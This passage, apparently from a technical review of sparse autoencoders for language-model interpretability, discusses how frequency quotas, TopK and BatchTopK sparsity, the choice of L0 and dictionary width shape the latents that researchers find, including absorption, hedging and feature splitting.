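with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta$ about 6.8 for GPT-2 small. This is a form of Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies. Before rounding, the 100th latent gets about 94 times the quota of the 10,000th. The ranking can still reflect the data, because Ayonrinde first trains the dictionary without quotas. But a plot of frequency against rank would only reproduce the formula.

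The formula has some empirical support. It fits the frequencies of latents in Gao and colleagues' public dictionaries well ($R^2 = 0.98$). Zipf quotas also preserved the language model's predictions better than equal quotas, by more than 10 percent of "loss recovered". Ayonrinde takes this as further evidence that features differ in frequency.

That is good evidence against equal frequencies, but weaker evidence that GPT-2's features follow this curve. Before training, roughly the 3,000 most frequent latents of a dictionary already follow the curve, compared with about 24,000 after training. Ayonrinde also speculates that latents that happen to fire often early in training get more updates, which makes them more useful and so makes them fire even more. If that is right, the curve comes partly from how SAEs learn.

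The rarest latents in Gao and colleagues' dictionaries fire less often than the Zipf's law curve predicts. Ayonrinde regards these latents as underused and adds a loss for the "dying" ones, meaning those in the rarest quarter that fire less than 60% as often as predicted. Ayonrinde may be right, since training learns rare features slowly. But GPT-2 might have many features that are rarer than Zipf's law predicts, in which case the extra loss would remove a real departure from the curve.

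*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that generates synthetic data with planted features, now makes the same assumption by default. It gives the features Zipf frequencies, citing Ayonrinde's paper and work on word frequencies. Users can choose other distributions, and would need to in order to test whether a dictionary can recover frequencies that don't follow Zipf's law.

Even without quotas, a latent's firing rate can be a bad estimate of how common a concept is. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent that fires on 86.8% of sampled tokens. Its automated description is of a detailed comparison with earlier images, but the description is only moderately good at predicting when the latent fires (F1 score of 0.67). The firing rate therefore doesn't establish that 87% of tokens in these radiology texts involve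 such a comparison. Labelling a sample of the texts would measure that share much more directly.

### When the balance belongs to the model

Mixture-of-experts language models are trained with the same load-balancing loss, which *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes as still the dominant approach for large ones. Here the loss shapes the model itself. The experts compute the model's outputs, so if each handles about the same share of tokens, that balance is a real property of the model. Anyone can check it by counting the router's choices, without training a dictionary.

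The side effects of load balancing are also real properties of the model. Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025) argue in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* that pushing for uniform use of experts can make routing inconsistent during training, so that several experts learn the same things. Their alternative loss encourages the router to send similar tokens to the same experts, and it led to 36% faster convergence and less redundancy. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* that equal use doesn't stop experts from computing nearly the same thing for the same token.

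Some developers drop the load-balancing loss because it can conflict with expert specialization. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) describes a method that instead adds a bias to each expert's router score. After each batch, the method raises the bias if the expert was underused and lowers it if the expert was overused. This removes the extra loss term from training but still steers the model toward using the experts equally.

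A dictionary that reuses the model's router, like the one Bistras and Johnson built for Gemma 4, has the same groups as the model and the same share of tokens in each. A Switch SAE trained on the same activations would have its own router and balancing loss, which would push its shares toward equality regardless of what Gemma's router did. Even if both routers produced equal shares, they could group the tokens in completely different ways.

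## What follows from letting a fixed number of features be active?

Routing and load balancing affect which latents can be active on a token and how often each one is active. TopK fixes the number of active latents at k. Researchers have to choose k, and a value that is too low changes the latents themselves, because training then turns each one into a mixture of several features.

### What a fixed k saves

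With TopK, researchers don't have to search for a suitable $\lambda$, and they can compare dictionaries more easily. Other rules can't set an exact number of active features, so Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between runs of those rules to compare them with TopK at the same L0.

Dropping the penalty also removes a bias toward small activations. Suppose a latent's correct activation is $a$ and its decoder direction has length 1. The classic loss for an activation $z$ is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so training makes the activation too small by $\lambda/2$. TopK has no term that shrinks the activations it keeps.

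The decoder also needs less computation, since it only has to add up k directions. With a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, the encoder needs about 75 million multiplications per token. The decoder needs about 0.1 million with k = 50 and 0.5 million with k = 200, so raising k adds almost nothing to the total. A small k mainly saves time for the person reading the output, who has 50 latents per token to look at instead of 200.

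Reconstruction error keeps falling as k, the number of active latents, grows, so it can't show where to stop. Other scores favor different values of k. Gao and colleagues measured how well the best single latent of a GPT-2 small dictionary did on each of 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or language. The scores first improved with k and then got worse. Descriptions based on simple token patterns, however, fitted best when k was low. A researcher who wants latents that are easy to describe will therefore tend to choose a lower k than one who wants latents that detect known properties.

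### Thirty-two latents for an empty token

The fixed number of active latents is most clearly too high at the marker that opens each text. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its activation at the marker can't depend on the text that follows and is the same every time. One latent could describe that activation exactly, but TopK with k = 32 activates the same 32 latents each time. Anyone who counted which latents fire together would find these 32 in a tight group, but the group would result from the choice of k.

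BatchTopK keeps the $kB$ strongest activations across a batch of $B$ tokens, regardless of how many fall on each token. With k = 32 and 4,096 tokens, it keeps 131,072 activations. The marker can use one of them, leaving the rest for tokens that need more features. Bussmann and colleagues trained on texts of 128 tokens, and the cluster of very low counts in their dictionary contained close to 1 in 128 tokens, which matches one marker per text.

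During training, whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other texts in the batch. That would be awkward when the dictionary is used, so after training researchers replace the rule with a single threshold, which is the weakest activation kept in each batch, averaged across batches. Bussmann and colleagues also tried running a dictionary trained with TopK under BatchTopK, and the reverse, and both combinations performed poorly. The training rule therefore affects which latents the dictionary contains, as well as which of them fire.

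Researchers sometimes replace TopK anyway, to save compute. Under TopK, a latent is active only if it ranks among the k strongest, so a tool that needs one latent has to compute them all. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes probes built on a GPT-4o dictionary with k = 64. The probes replace TopK with a shared threshold that leaves 64 latents active on average, so each latent can be computed separately. The swap may do less harm here than in Bussmann and colleagues' test, because a probe uses the latents to predict a label and doesn't need a good reconstruction.

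### Why a low k mixes features

BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary from token to token, but the researcher still chooses the average. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when that average is wrong. They built activations from features they chose themselves, so they knew the true average, called L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest data set had five features at right angles to one another in 20 dimensions. Each was active 40% of the time, so on average two were active at once, a true L0 of 2. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK dictionary with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They then started another dictionary at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which moved it away from that solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up some of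 feature 0 but none of the other three features.

When feature 0 instead tended not to occur with the others, their latents contained a negative amount of it. This could be a serious problem in language, where most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". The mixing grew as they lowered L0 further, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the planted features.

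An example with two features shows why mixing them in one latent can reduce reconstruction error. Feature $f_1$ is "country" and $f_2$ is "in North America". Both have strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. On 40% of tokens only $f_1$ is active (Japan), on 40% both are (Canada), and on the rest neither is. The dictionary has two latents but may use only one per token. If the latents match the features, the country latent reconstructs Japan perfectly but leaves out Canada's $f_2$, which gives a squared error of 1. The average error is $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$.

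Now let the country latent point partly towards $f_2$:

$$l_1 = \frac{\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, the error on Japan rises from 0 to 0.308, but the error on Canada falls from 1 to 0.077. The average error is about 0.154, less than half the average error with the correct latent.

This calculation keeps the other latent fixed at $f_2$. If training can move it too, the error can fall to zero. This happens when the country latent stays at $f_1$ and the other latent points halfway between $f_1$ and $f_2$, where it reconstructs Canada exactly. But someone reading the output would then see the country latent fire on Japan and not on Canada. This is the same failure as absorption, in which the latent for "dog" takes over part of "animal".

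### Why every latent suffers

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a version for any number of features. Suppose the dictionary is correct, features $i$ and $j$ both have strength 1 when active, and the latent for $i$ is tilted towards $j$ by a tenth of its length. On tokens where both features are active but the latent for $j$ narrowly missed being selected, the squared error falls from 1 to about 0.80. On tokens where $j$ is absent, it rises from 0 to about 0.01. The tilt lowers the average error if the first case makes up as few as 5% of the tokens where latent $i$ fires, and a smaller tilt does so at even lower rates. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of the error, and the same reasoning applies to every pair of features for which such tokens exist.

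TopK creates structure the model lacks as soon as some token has more than k active features. Setting k to the true average doesn't prevent this, because many tokens have more active features than the average.

The proof predicts that latent $i$ will tilt towards feature $j$ if the two features ever occur together. But in the experiments, it tilted towards $j$ when the features were positively correlated, away from $j$ when they were negatively correlated, and not at all when they were uncorrelated. This is probably because the proof leaves out the offset that SAEs add to every reconstruction. The offset can supply the average amount of feature $j$, so latent $i$ only has to correct for the difference between that average and the amount present when it fires. That difference is zero if the features are uncorrelated.

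This would mean that the damage depends on how correlated a model's features are. In language they surely are, and each feature has many others that it tends to accompany or exclude. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imitated this with 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11:

| L0 of the SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent is a mixture, and those for common features are the worst |
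| 11 | The latents match the planted features |
| 18 | Many latents are still correct, others are mixtures |

Researchers already knew that a very high L0 is harmful, because the dictionary stops being sparse. These results suggest that a low L0 can do more damage, because it corrupts every latent.

### The plot that rejects the correct dictionary

Papers on new kinds of SAE usually plot reconstruction against L0 and judge the method with the best reconstruction at a given L0 to be the best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this criterion on the data set with 50 features. They built a correct dictionary by hand from the planted features and let it use five latents per token, the same number as the SAE with an L0 of 5. The correct dictionary had an error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE, whose latents were all mixed.

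The gap widens as L0 gets lower. With an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct dictionary, though their latents hardly resembled the planted features. A training method that always found a model's true features would therefore look worse than existing methods on the usual plot wherever L0 was below the true value. Nobody knows the true value for a language model, so readers can't tell which part of the plot to trust.

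### Checking whether k is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a check that doesn't require knowing the true features. On any given token, most features are absent. If each latent matches one feature, and the features are nearly at right angles, most decoder directions should barely overlap with the activation. A mixed latent contains parts of many features, some of which are probably present, so its direction will overlap with the activation more often.

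To measure this, they project every activation in a batch of $b$ tokens onto the decoder direction of every latent, whether or not it fired. They pool all the projections, sort them from largest to smallest into a list $z_{\downarrow}$, and read off one value:

$$s_n = z_{\downarrow}[\,n \cdot b\,]$$

The score $s_n$ is the value that about $n$ projections per token exceed. $n$ must be well above any plausible L0, and in practice a little under half the dictionary's width worked well. A researcher trains dictionaries at many settings of L0 and looks for one with a low $s_n$. On the data with 50 features, $s_n$ reached its minimum at the true L0 of 11 for both values of $n$ tested.

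In BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, $s_n$ at layer 5 rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Above that, the curve was long and shallow, with its minimum somewhere in the shallow part. In a separate test on more than 100 classification tasks, probes that could use only a few latents did best at an L0 of around 200, just before the sharp rise. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave a clearer minimum of $s_n$, also at an L0 near 200. At layer 12 of Gemma, the BatchTopK minimum was at an L0 between 200 and 250.

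Agreement with the probes is good evidence that an L0 of 10 or 20 is too low for these models, but weaker evidence for 200 in particular. At layer 5, the advice to use the bend in the curve rather than its minimum fits the probing results, so those results are partly being used to interpret the check they are supposed to confirm. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also consider the check imperfect, because $s_n$ sometimes stays low when L0 is far too high.

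There may not be one correct L0. At layer 12, most projections were closer to zero with an L0 of 750 than with an L0 of 200, but a separate group of projections had very large values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU can give each latent its own threshold, and it performed much better at high L0 in the probing tests. It also settled near the true L0 on the synthetic data over a wide range of penalty strengths.

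The best L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. With 25 latents for the 50 planted features, the least mixed dictionaries had an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that were active at once. An L0 of 200 for Gemma therefore applies to a dictionary of a particular width and doesn't show that Gemma uses 200 features per token.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed public dictionaries on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing them, and found that most have an L0 below 100. If the estimate for Gemma is roughly right and holds for other models, many of the latents that researchers have labelled are mixtures of features. Researchers who label a latent from its strongest examples could easily miss this, because the main feature will usually dominate those examples.

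### When does a hard limit help?

Setting k correctly does not always ensure that an SAE recovers the true features. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, all the SAEs had an L0 of 20, the true value. TopK recovered nearly all of the equally common features, but BatchTopK recovered almost none. BatchTopK did not have this problem with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50 features.

The main difference is probably crowding. Fifty features can all be at right angles to each other in 100 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, in random directions, so each overlaps with many others. Many different sets of 20 latents can then add up to nearly the same activation, so a low error no longer identifies the correct set. The researchers counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, an angle of up to 37 degrees. This threshold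 is lenient, but random directions in 100 dimensions would almost never be that close.

They also ran the same kinds of SAE on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose planted features are correlated. There they measured the average cosine similarity between planted features and their best-matching latents.

| Planted features | Measure | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200, equally common | Recovered | 99.9% | 0.1% |
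| 3,200, most of them rare | Recovered | 43% | 7–9% |
| SynthSAEBench, k = 20 | Average best match | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| SynthSAEBench, k = 100 | Average best match | 0.83 | 0.49 |

TopK thus keeps its advantage when features are correlated. The bottom two rows also suggest that a low k hurts TopK, since its match improved a lot when k rose from 20 to 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but expected their results to apply to it because it is so similar to BatchTopK. They seem to be right about the direction of the effect. But the two rules differ by a factor of a thousand in the top row, so the best k for one may not be the best for the other.

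It is unclear whether the advantage carries over to language models. On Gemma 2 2B, fully trained TopK dictionaries did not score clearly higher than versions with parts frozen at random values, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success is an artifact of the simplified data. They may be right, but if freezing parts of a dictionary barely changes its scores, the scores are also a poor way to tell which rule recovers more features.

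A hard limit on the number of active latents helps less when many features are rare. In the test behind the second row, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million samples to about 6 in 100. Even with a hard limit, the dictionary can leave out a rare feature and add little to the total error.

### Which concepts each rule can pick out

Hindupur and colleagues give a more general account of what an activation rule does. The encoder first computes a raw score for each latent. The rule then replaces this list of scores $v$ with the nearest list in some permitted set $S$:

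$$\Pi_S(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \|\pi - v\|_2^2$$

The classic SAE uses ReLU, for which $S$ contains every list without negative entries. TopK also limits the list to at most k positive entries. The scores (3, 1, −2) therefore become (3, 1, 0) under ReLU and (3, 0, 0) under TopK with k = 1. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a similar projection that switches each latent on or off.

The set $S$ limits the region of activation space in which a latent can fire. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, a latent can fire anywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Under TopK, a latent fires only if its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest, so its region is made up of pyramids that widen with distance from a common point. If a concept occupies a region of another shape, no single latent can fire on exactly that region.

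Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points in a plane, where each cluster represented a concept. A straight line could separate a cluster from the rest if it was far from the origin, but not if it was close. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent fires on every point of a concept and on no others. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but never exceeded 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK had moderate scores on both.

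A more direct test of k used five clusters in 128-dimensional space, which varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions in which the cluster varied. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the more complex clusters and reached 80% on nearly all of them. The clusters resemble Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tokens with too many active features, because a point that can vary in 30 independent ways needs about 30 numbers to describe it, but TopK with k = 8 supplies only eight.

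In small transformers that Hindupur and colleagues trained on an artificial grammar, the activations for different parts of speech also varied in different numbers of dimensions, and TopK needed a different k for each to bring the error down to 5%. With any single k, TopK would describe some parts of speech well and others badly, and a reader might conclude that the model represents some of them more clearly.

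These experiments support the claim that each rule favours concepts of a certain shape, but they are weaker evidence that the shapes of concepts in large language models cause the same failures. In the synthetic data, every point belongs to exactly one cluster, whereas on the usual account of superposition, a token has many features active at once. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping concepts may behave differently.

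SpaDE, a rule designed to fit the study's data, activates latents according to how close the activation is to a stored point, and lets the number of active latents vary. It reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster. But it also split one of the clusters in two, so a rule that removes one tool-induced regularity can introduce another.

### Choosing latents one at a time

All the rules so far also save compute by scoring the latents only once. The encoder multiplies the activation by its matrix, and the rule picks all the active latents from the resulting scores. This works well when decoder directions are nearly at right angles. When two directions are similar, their latents both score highly on the same input, even if only one is needed.

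For example, suppose three latents in a plane have directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $d_3 = (0, 1)$, and the activation is $x = (4, 1)$. If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the scores are 4, 3.8 and 1. TopK with k = 2 keeps $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the reconstruction is about (7.0, 2.3) because it counts their shared part twice. In contrast, $4d_1 + d_3$ reconstructs $x$ exactly. A trained encoder can avoid some of this double counting by using different directions from the decoder, but the simplest way for training to prevent it is to keep the decoder directions apart.

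Matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing, chooses latents in sequence. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built an SAE around it:

1. Start with the whole activation (minus the offset) as the remainder.
2. Find the latent whose direction has the largest projection from the remainder.
3. Add that latent to the reconstruction and subtract its contribution from the remainder.
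4. Repeat until the allowed number of steps is used up.

In the example, the method picks $d_1$ first, with an activation of 4. This leaves a remainder of (0, 1). The three latents score 0, 0.6 and 1 on that remainder, so the method picks $d_3$ next, and the reconstruction is exact. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the latent just chosen, so a near-copy of that latent scores low in the next step.

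Running the encoder for multiple steps takes more compute because it has to score every latent again at each step. A direct implementation of 50 steps with one of the Qwen-Scope dictionaries would take about 13 billion multiplications per token at a single layer, more than Qwen3-8B itself needs to process the token.

Costa and colleagues compared the method with four single-pass SAEs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. With 10 active latents per image, the method reconstructed the images better, and it kept improving as the dictionary grew while the others levelled off. Its decoder directions were more alike than those of any single-pass SAE, but the ones it combined for a given image were less alike. TopK's directions were the least alike of all five. Every SAE was trained on the same images, so the data alone can't explain why the TopK directions are nearly at right angles.

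*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion paper, applies the same approach to concepts with levels, such as "animal" above "dog" and "cat". Earlier work on language models found that parent and child concepts tend to lie at right angles, while concepts on the same level may overlap. On synthetic trees with this structure, the matching-pursuit SAE preserved the relations both within and between levels, and existing SAEs did not. Researchers could also change its number of active latents after training, and its reconstruction improved with every added step, whereas SAEs trained for a fixed k often got worse when k changed.

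The method could still suggest levels where none exist, because it always picks the latent with the largest projection first, and so some order from large to small contributions would appear in almost any data. On MNIST, latents resembling whole digits tended to come first, followed by pen strokes that refined them, which Costa and colleagues take as a hint of hierarchy. Running the method on data with planted features but no levels would show how much of this apparent hierarchy comes from the method.

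Matching pursuit also exposes the assumption, in the checks for a low k, that the true features are at right angles. Besides $s_n$, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring mixing by the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. They prove, under this assumption, that mixing a shared feature into several latents raises the average. If "dog" and "cat" overlap in the model, the correct dictionary has similar directions too, and someone who chose the dictionary with the lowest average similarity might reject it.

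## Does a wider dictionary reveal finer concepts or create them?

Researchers have to choose a dictionary's width as well as its k, and their budget usually limits the choice. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. All were trained on the same amount of data, so the widest took about 16 times as much compute as the narrowest. The width affects both which concepts appear in the dictionary and when their latents fire, even though none of these widths is an estimate of how many features the model has.

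### When one latent becomes several

In a wider dictionary, several specific latents often replace a general one. Researchers call this feature splitting, though it is the latents that split. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A wider dictionary had three latents instead, for letters, digits and encoded text.

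*A is for Absorption* describes a Gemma Scope dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". To detect such splits, the researchers trained a probe to recognize the letter from the best single latent, then from the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

The finer concepts are real here, because the model receives "l" and "L" as different tokens. But the activations also contain general information about the letter, since probes trained directly on them recognized first letters better than the best-matching latents of any Gemma Scope dictionary tested. Someone who found only these two latents might conclude that the model has no general concept of the letter.

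### Why a general latent falls silent

Absorption is harder to notice. A Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", because a latent for that word fires instead.

The "short" latent points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly as the general latent would, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Deleting it lowered the model's score for the correct first letter far more than deleting any other latent. After the researchers removed its "starts with S" part, deleting the rest had little effect. The model therefore represents that "short" starts with S, and the exception exists only in the dictionary.

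Training favours this exception because it saves an active latent at no cost in accuracy. Let $f_1$ be "starts with S" and $f_2$ be "short", with strength 1 and directions at right angles. The word "short" always has both features. *A is for Absorption* gives the two latents these encoder vectors $e$ and decoder vectors $d$:

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2,\quad d_1 = f_1, \qquad e_2 = f_2,\quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

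With $\delta = 0$, each latent matches one feature. With $\delta = 1$, absorption is complete. On "sand", only the general latent fires, and the reconstruction is $f_1$, as it should be. On "short", the general latent has an activation of $1-\delta$ and the specific one has an activation of 1, which gives

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the total activation on "short" falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. At $\delta = 1$ the general latent is off on "short". If 20% of tokens have only $f_1$ and 5% have both features, the average number of active latents per token falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

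Each step towards absorption lowers the classic penalty on total activation. The proof lets $d_2$ grow longer than 1, but if its length has to stay at 1, the total activation on "short" still falls, from 2 to about 1.41. TopK has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of the k places on "short" for a latent that can reduce the remaining error. So any limit on the number of active latents encourages absorption.

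A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, and each one can create another exception. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, and the researchers found it in every SAE they tested. Their measure probably misses many cases, because it only counts those where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent dominates.

This problem doesn't show up in the usual scores. When Karvonen and colleagues widened the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, descriptions of the latents generally became more accurate and the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better, but absorption got worse in almost every design.

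### What a narrow dictionary mixes together

A dictionary too narrow to have a latent for "short" distorts the "starts with S" latent in a different way. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that the latent for one feature picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. They call this hedging. A low L0 causes similar mixing, but hedging happens because the dictionary has too few latents in total.

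Suppose there is one latent for both features, with the same frequencies as before. Its direction lies at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$, and its activation is the projection onto that direction. The average squared error is then

$$E(\theta) = 0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the error on words like "sand", and the second is the error on "short". A latent that matches $f_1$ exactly has an error of 0.050. The lowest error, 0.038, occurs about 13 degrees from $f_1$, where the latent contains 0.24 times as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$. When Chanin and colleagues trained a single-latent SAE with these frequencies, the ratio was about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, since "short" only appears when the latent would fire anyway.

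As with a low L0, the latent picked up a negative amount of $f_2$ if the two features tended to exclude each other. If they were independent, the latent matched $f_1$ correctly and the SAE's offset took up $f_2$, with a strength equal to $f_2$'s frequency. This supports the last section's suggestion that the offset keeps uncorrelated features from mixing.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continuing training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part, and its decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. The old latents did shift more along the new directions than along random ones. The shift was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still above zero at 65,536. In one case, a new latent fired on links to style sheets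 in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

Making a dictionary wider reduces hedging but creates more opportunities for absorption, so researchers are unlikely to avoid both by finding the right width.

### Are the latents of a wide dictionary basic units?

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, which would be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They tested completeness with stitching, their term for moving latents between dictionaries of different widths. They used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

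Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in a 768-latent dictionary. Adding one of these unmatched latents to the narrower dictionary usually reduced its error. For example, one of them fires on "make sure". On tokens where it fired, the narrower dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the wider dictionary's error was only 0.29 higher. Adding a latent that did have a close match usually increased the narrower dictionary's error, because the two matching latents contributed the same information twice. The researchers therefore had to remove the narrower dictionary's matching latents when they added the wider dictionary's versions.

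This is good evidence that wider dictionaries describe things that narrower ones miss. But wider dictionaries can also combine concepts that narrower ones keep apart. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, the SAE can use one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. A sparsity target favours the nine-latent version, even if the network stores colour and shape separately.

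"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide GPT-2 dictionary to find latents that combine simpler ones. The meta-SAE described each direction with about four of its 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right original latent out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

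However, a meta-SAE with a different width or sparsity might split the Einstein latent differently. This one also left about 45% of the variance in the decoder directions unexplained, and that remainder may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from these parts, but better evidence that separate latents in a wide dictionary have parts in common.

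Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary width gives a unique and complete list of basic units, and they recommend trying several widths for each task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

### How width divides a continuous quantity

Width also affects how finely an SAE divides a curve in activation space. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained classic SAEs on points from a circle, a simple example of a manifold (a curve or surface along which a concept varies). SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the circle into increasingly fine pieces. The circle stayed the same, so the SAE's width determined the number of pieces.

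The finer pieces lowered the loss slightly, which means they can compete with other features for latents. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a division of $N$ latents among features. If feature $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of tokens and gets $n_i$ latents, training minimizes

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on that feature. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one latent, and further latents don't help. For a curve, the loss may keep falling slowly.

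If a person's age matters on 1% of tokens, and the loss on those tokens falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ when $n$ latents represent age, then going from 100 to 101 latents lowers the average loss by about 0.000005. Ignoring the penalty for activating it, a first latent for a feature that occurs once in 200,000 tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. Training would therefore add a 101st latent for age before it added one for any rarer feature. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to a single curve.

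It is unclear whether this happens in real dictionaries. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs did not divide the shape into ever finer pieces, and extra latents soon stopped helping. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case is closer to language model activations.

Bhalla and colleagues looked at real curves in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including ages, temperatures, years and days of the week. When they moved an activation along a curve, say from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's answers changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses the continuous shape. Dictionaries with about 33,000 or 65,000 latents covered the curves with overlapping pieces, and used more latents than they needed to span them. (The number of pieces also depends on sparsity. In a synthetic test with 512 latents, a small group of latents covered each curve best when k was about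 4, and larger values brought in many redundant latents.)

When the inputs were calendar years, some latents picked out the decade, and others fired every ten years on the same final digit. The final-digit latents may reflect how the text is tokenized more than the shape of the curve, because Llama 3.1 splits a year like 1987 into "198" and "7", and the researchers read the activation at the last token.

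The individual latents agreed poorly across dictionaries. But when Bhalla and colleagues compared only activations from the same curve, the dictionaries arranged them in very similar ways. So the curve is much more likely than any of the borders to be part of Llama itself. The researchers could also recover whole curves by grouping latents according to which ones fire together or exclude one another. Comparing decoder directions worked less well.

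*Tree SAE* (2026) averages each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour to measure how much a dictionary combines concepts. Latents for adjacent pieces of a finely divided curve would also point in similar directions, so a high average could come from either a curve or latents that combine concepts, such as "blue square".

### Training several widths at once

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, don't commit to one width. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a dictionary in which the first few latents have to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full width. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss adds up the errors at each chosen size:

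$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

Training nested sets of latents to each reconstruct the model's activations discourages absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers. If the smallest set, the first 128 latents, includes one for "starts with S" but none for "short", it can represent the S in "short" only when the "starts with S" latent fires. The set's reconstruction error would rise if that latent didn't fire on "short".

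In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, absorption got only slightly worse as Matryoshka SAEs grew wider. At the usual values of L0, these SAEs did best on five of eight measures, including how well they separate concepts, although their reconstructions were slightly worse. Some of the advantage disappeared on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

The smallest sets are also very narrow dictionaries, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging and absorption cause errors with opposite signs. Hedging adds some "short" to the encoder vector for "starts with S", and absorption subtracts it. They gave the smaller sets less weight in the loss so that the errors would roughly cancel. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, they used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and gave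 each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. This improved several scores over both standard Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs. However, a single weight can't always cancel both errors for every feature.

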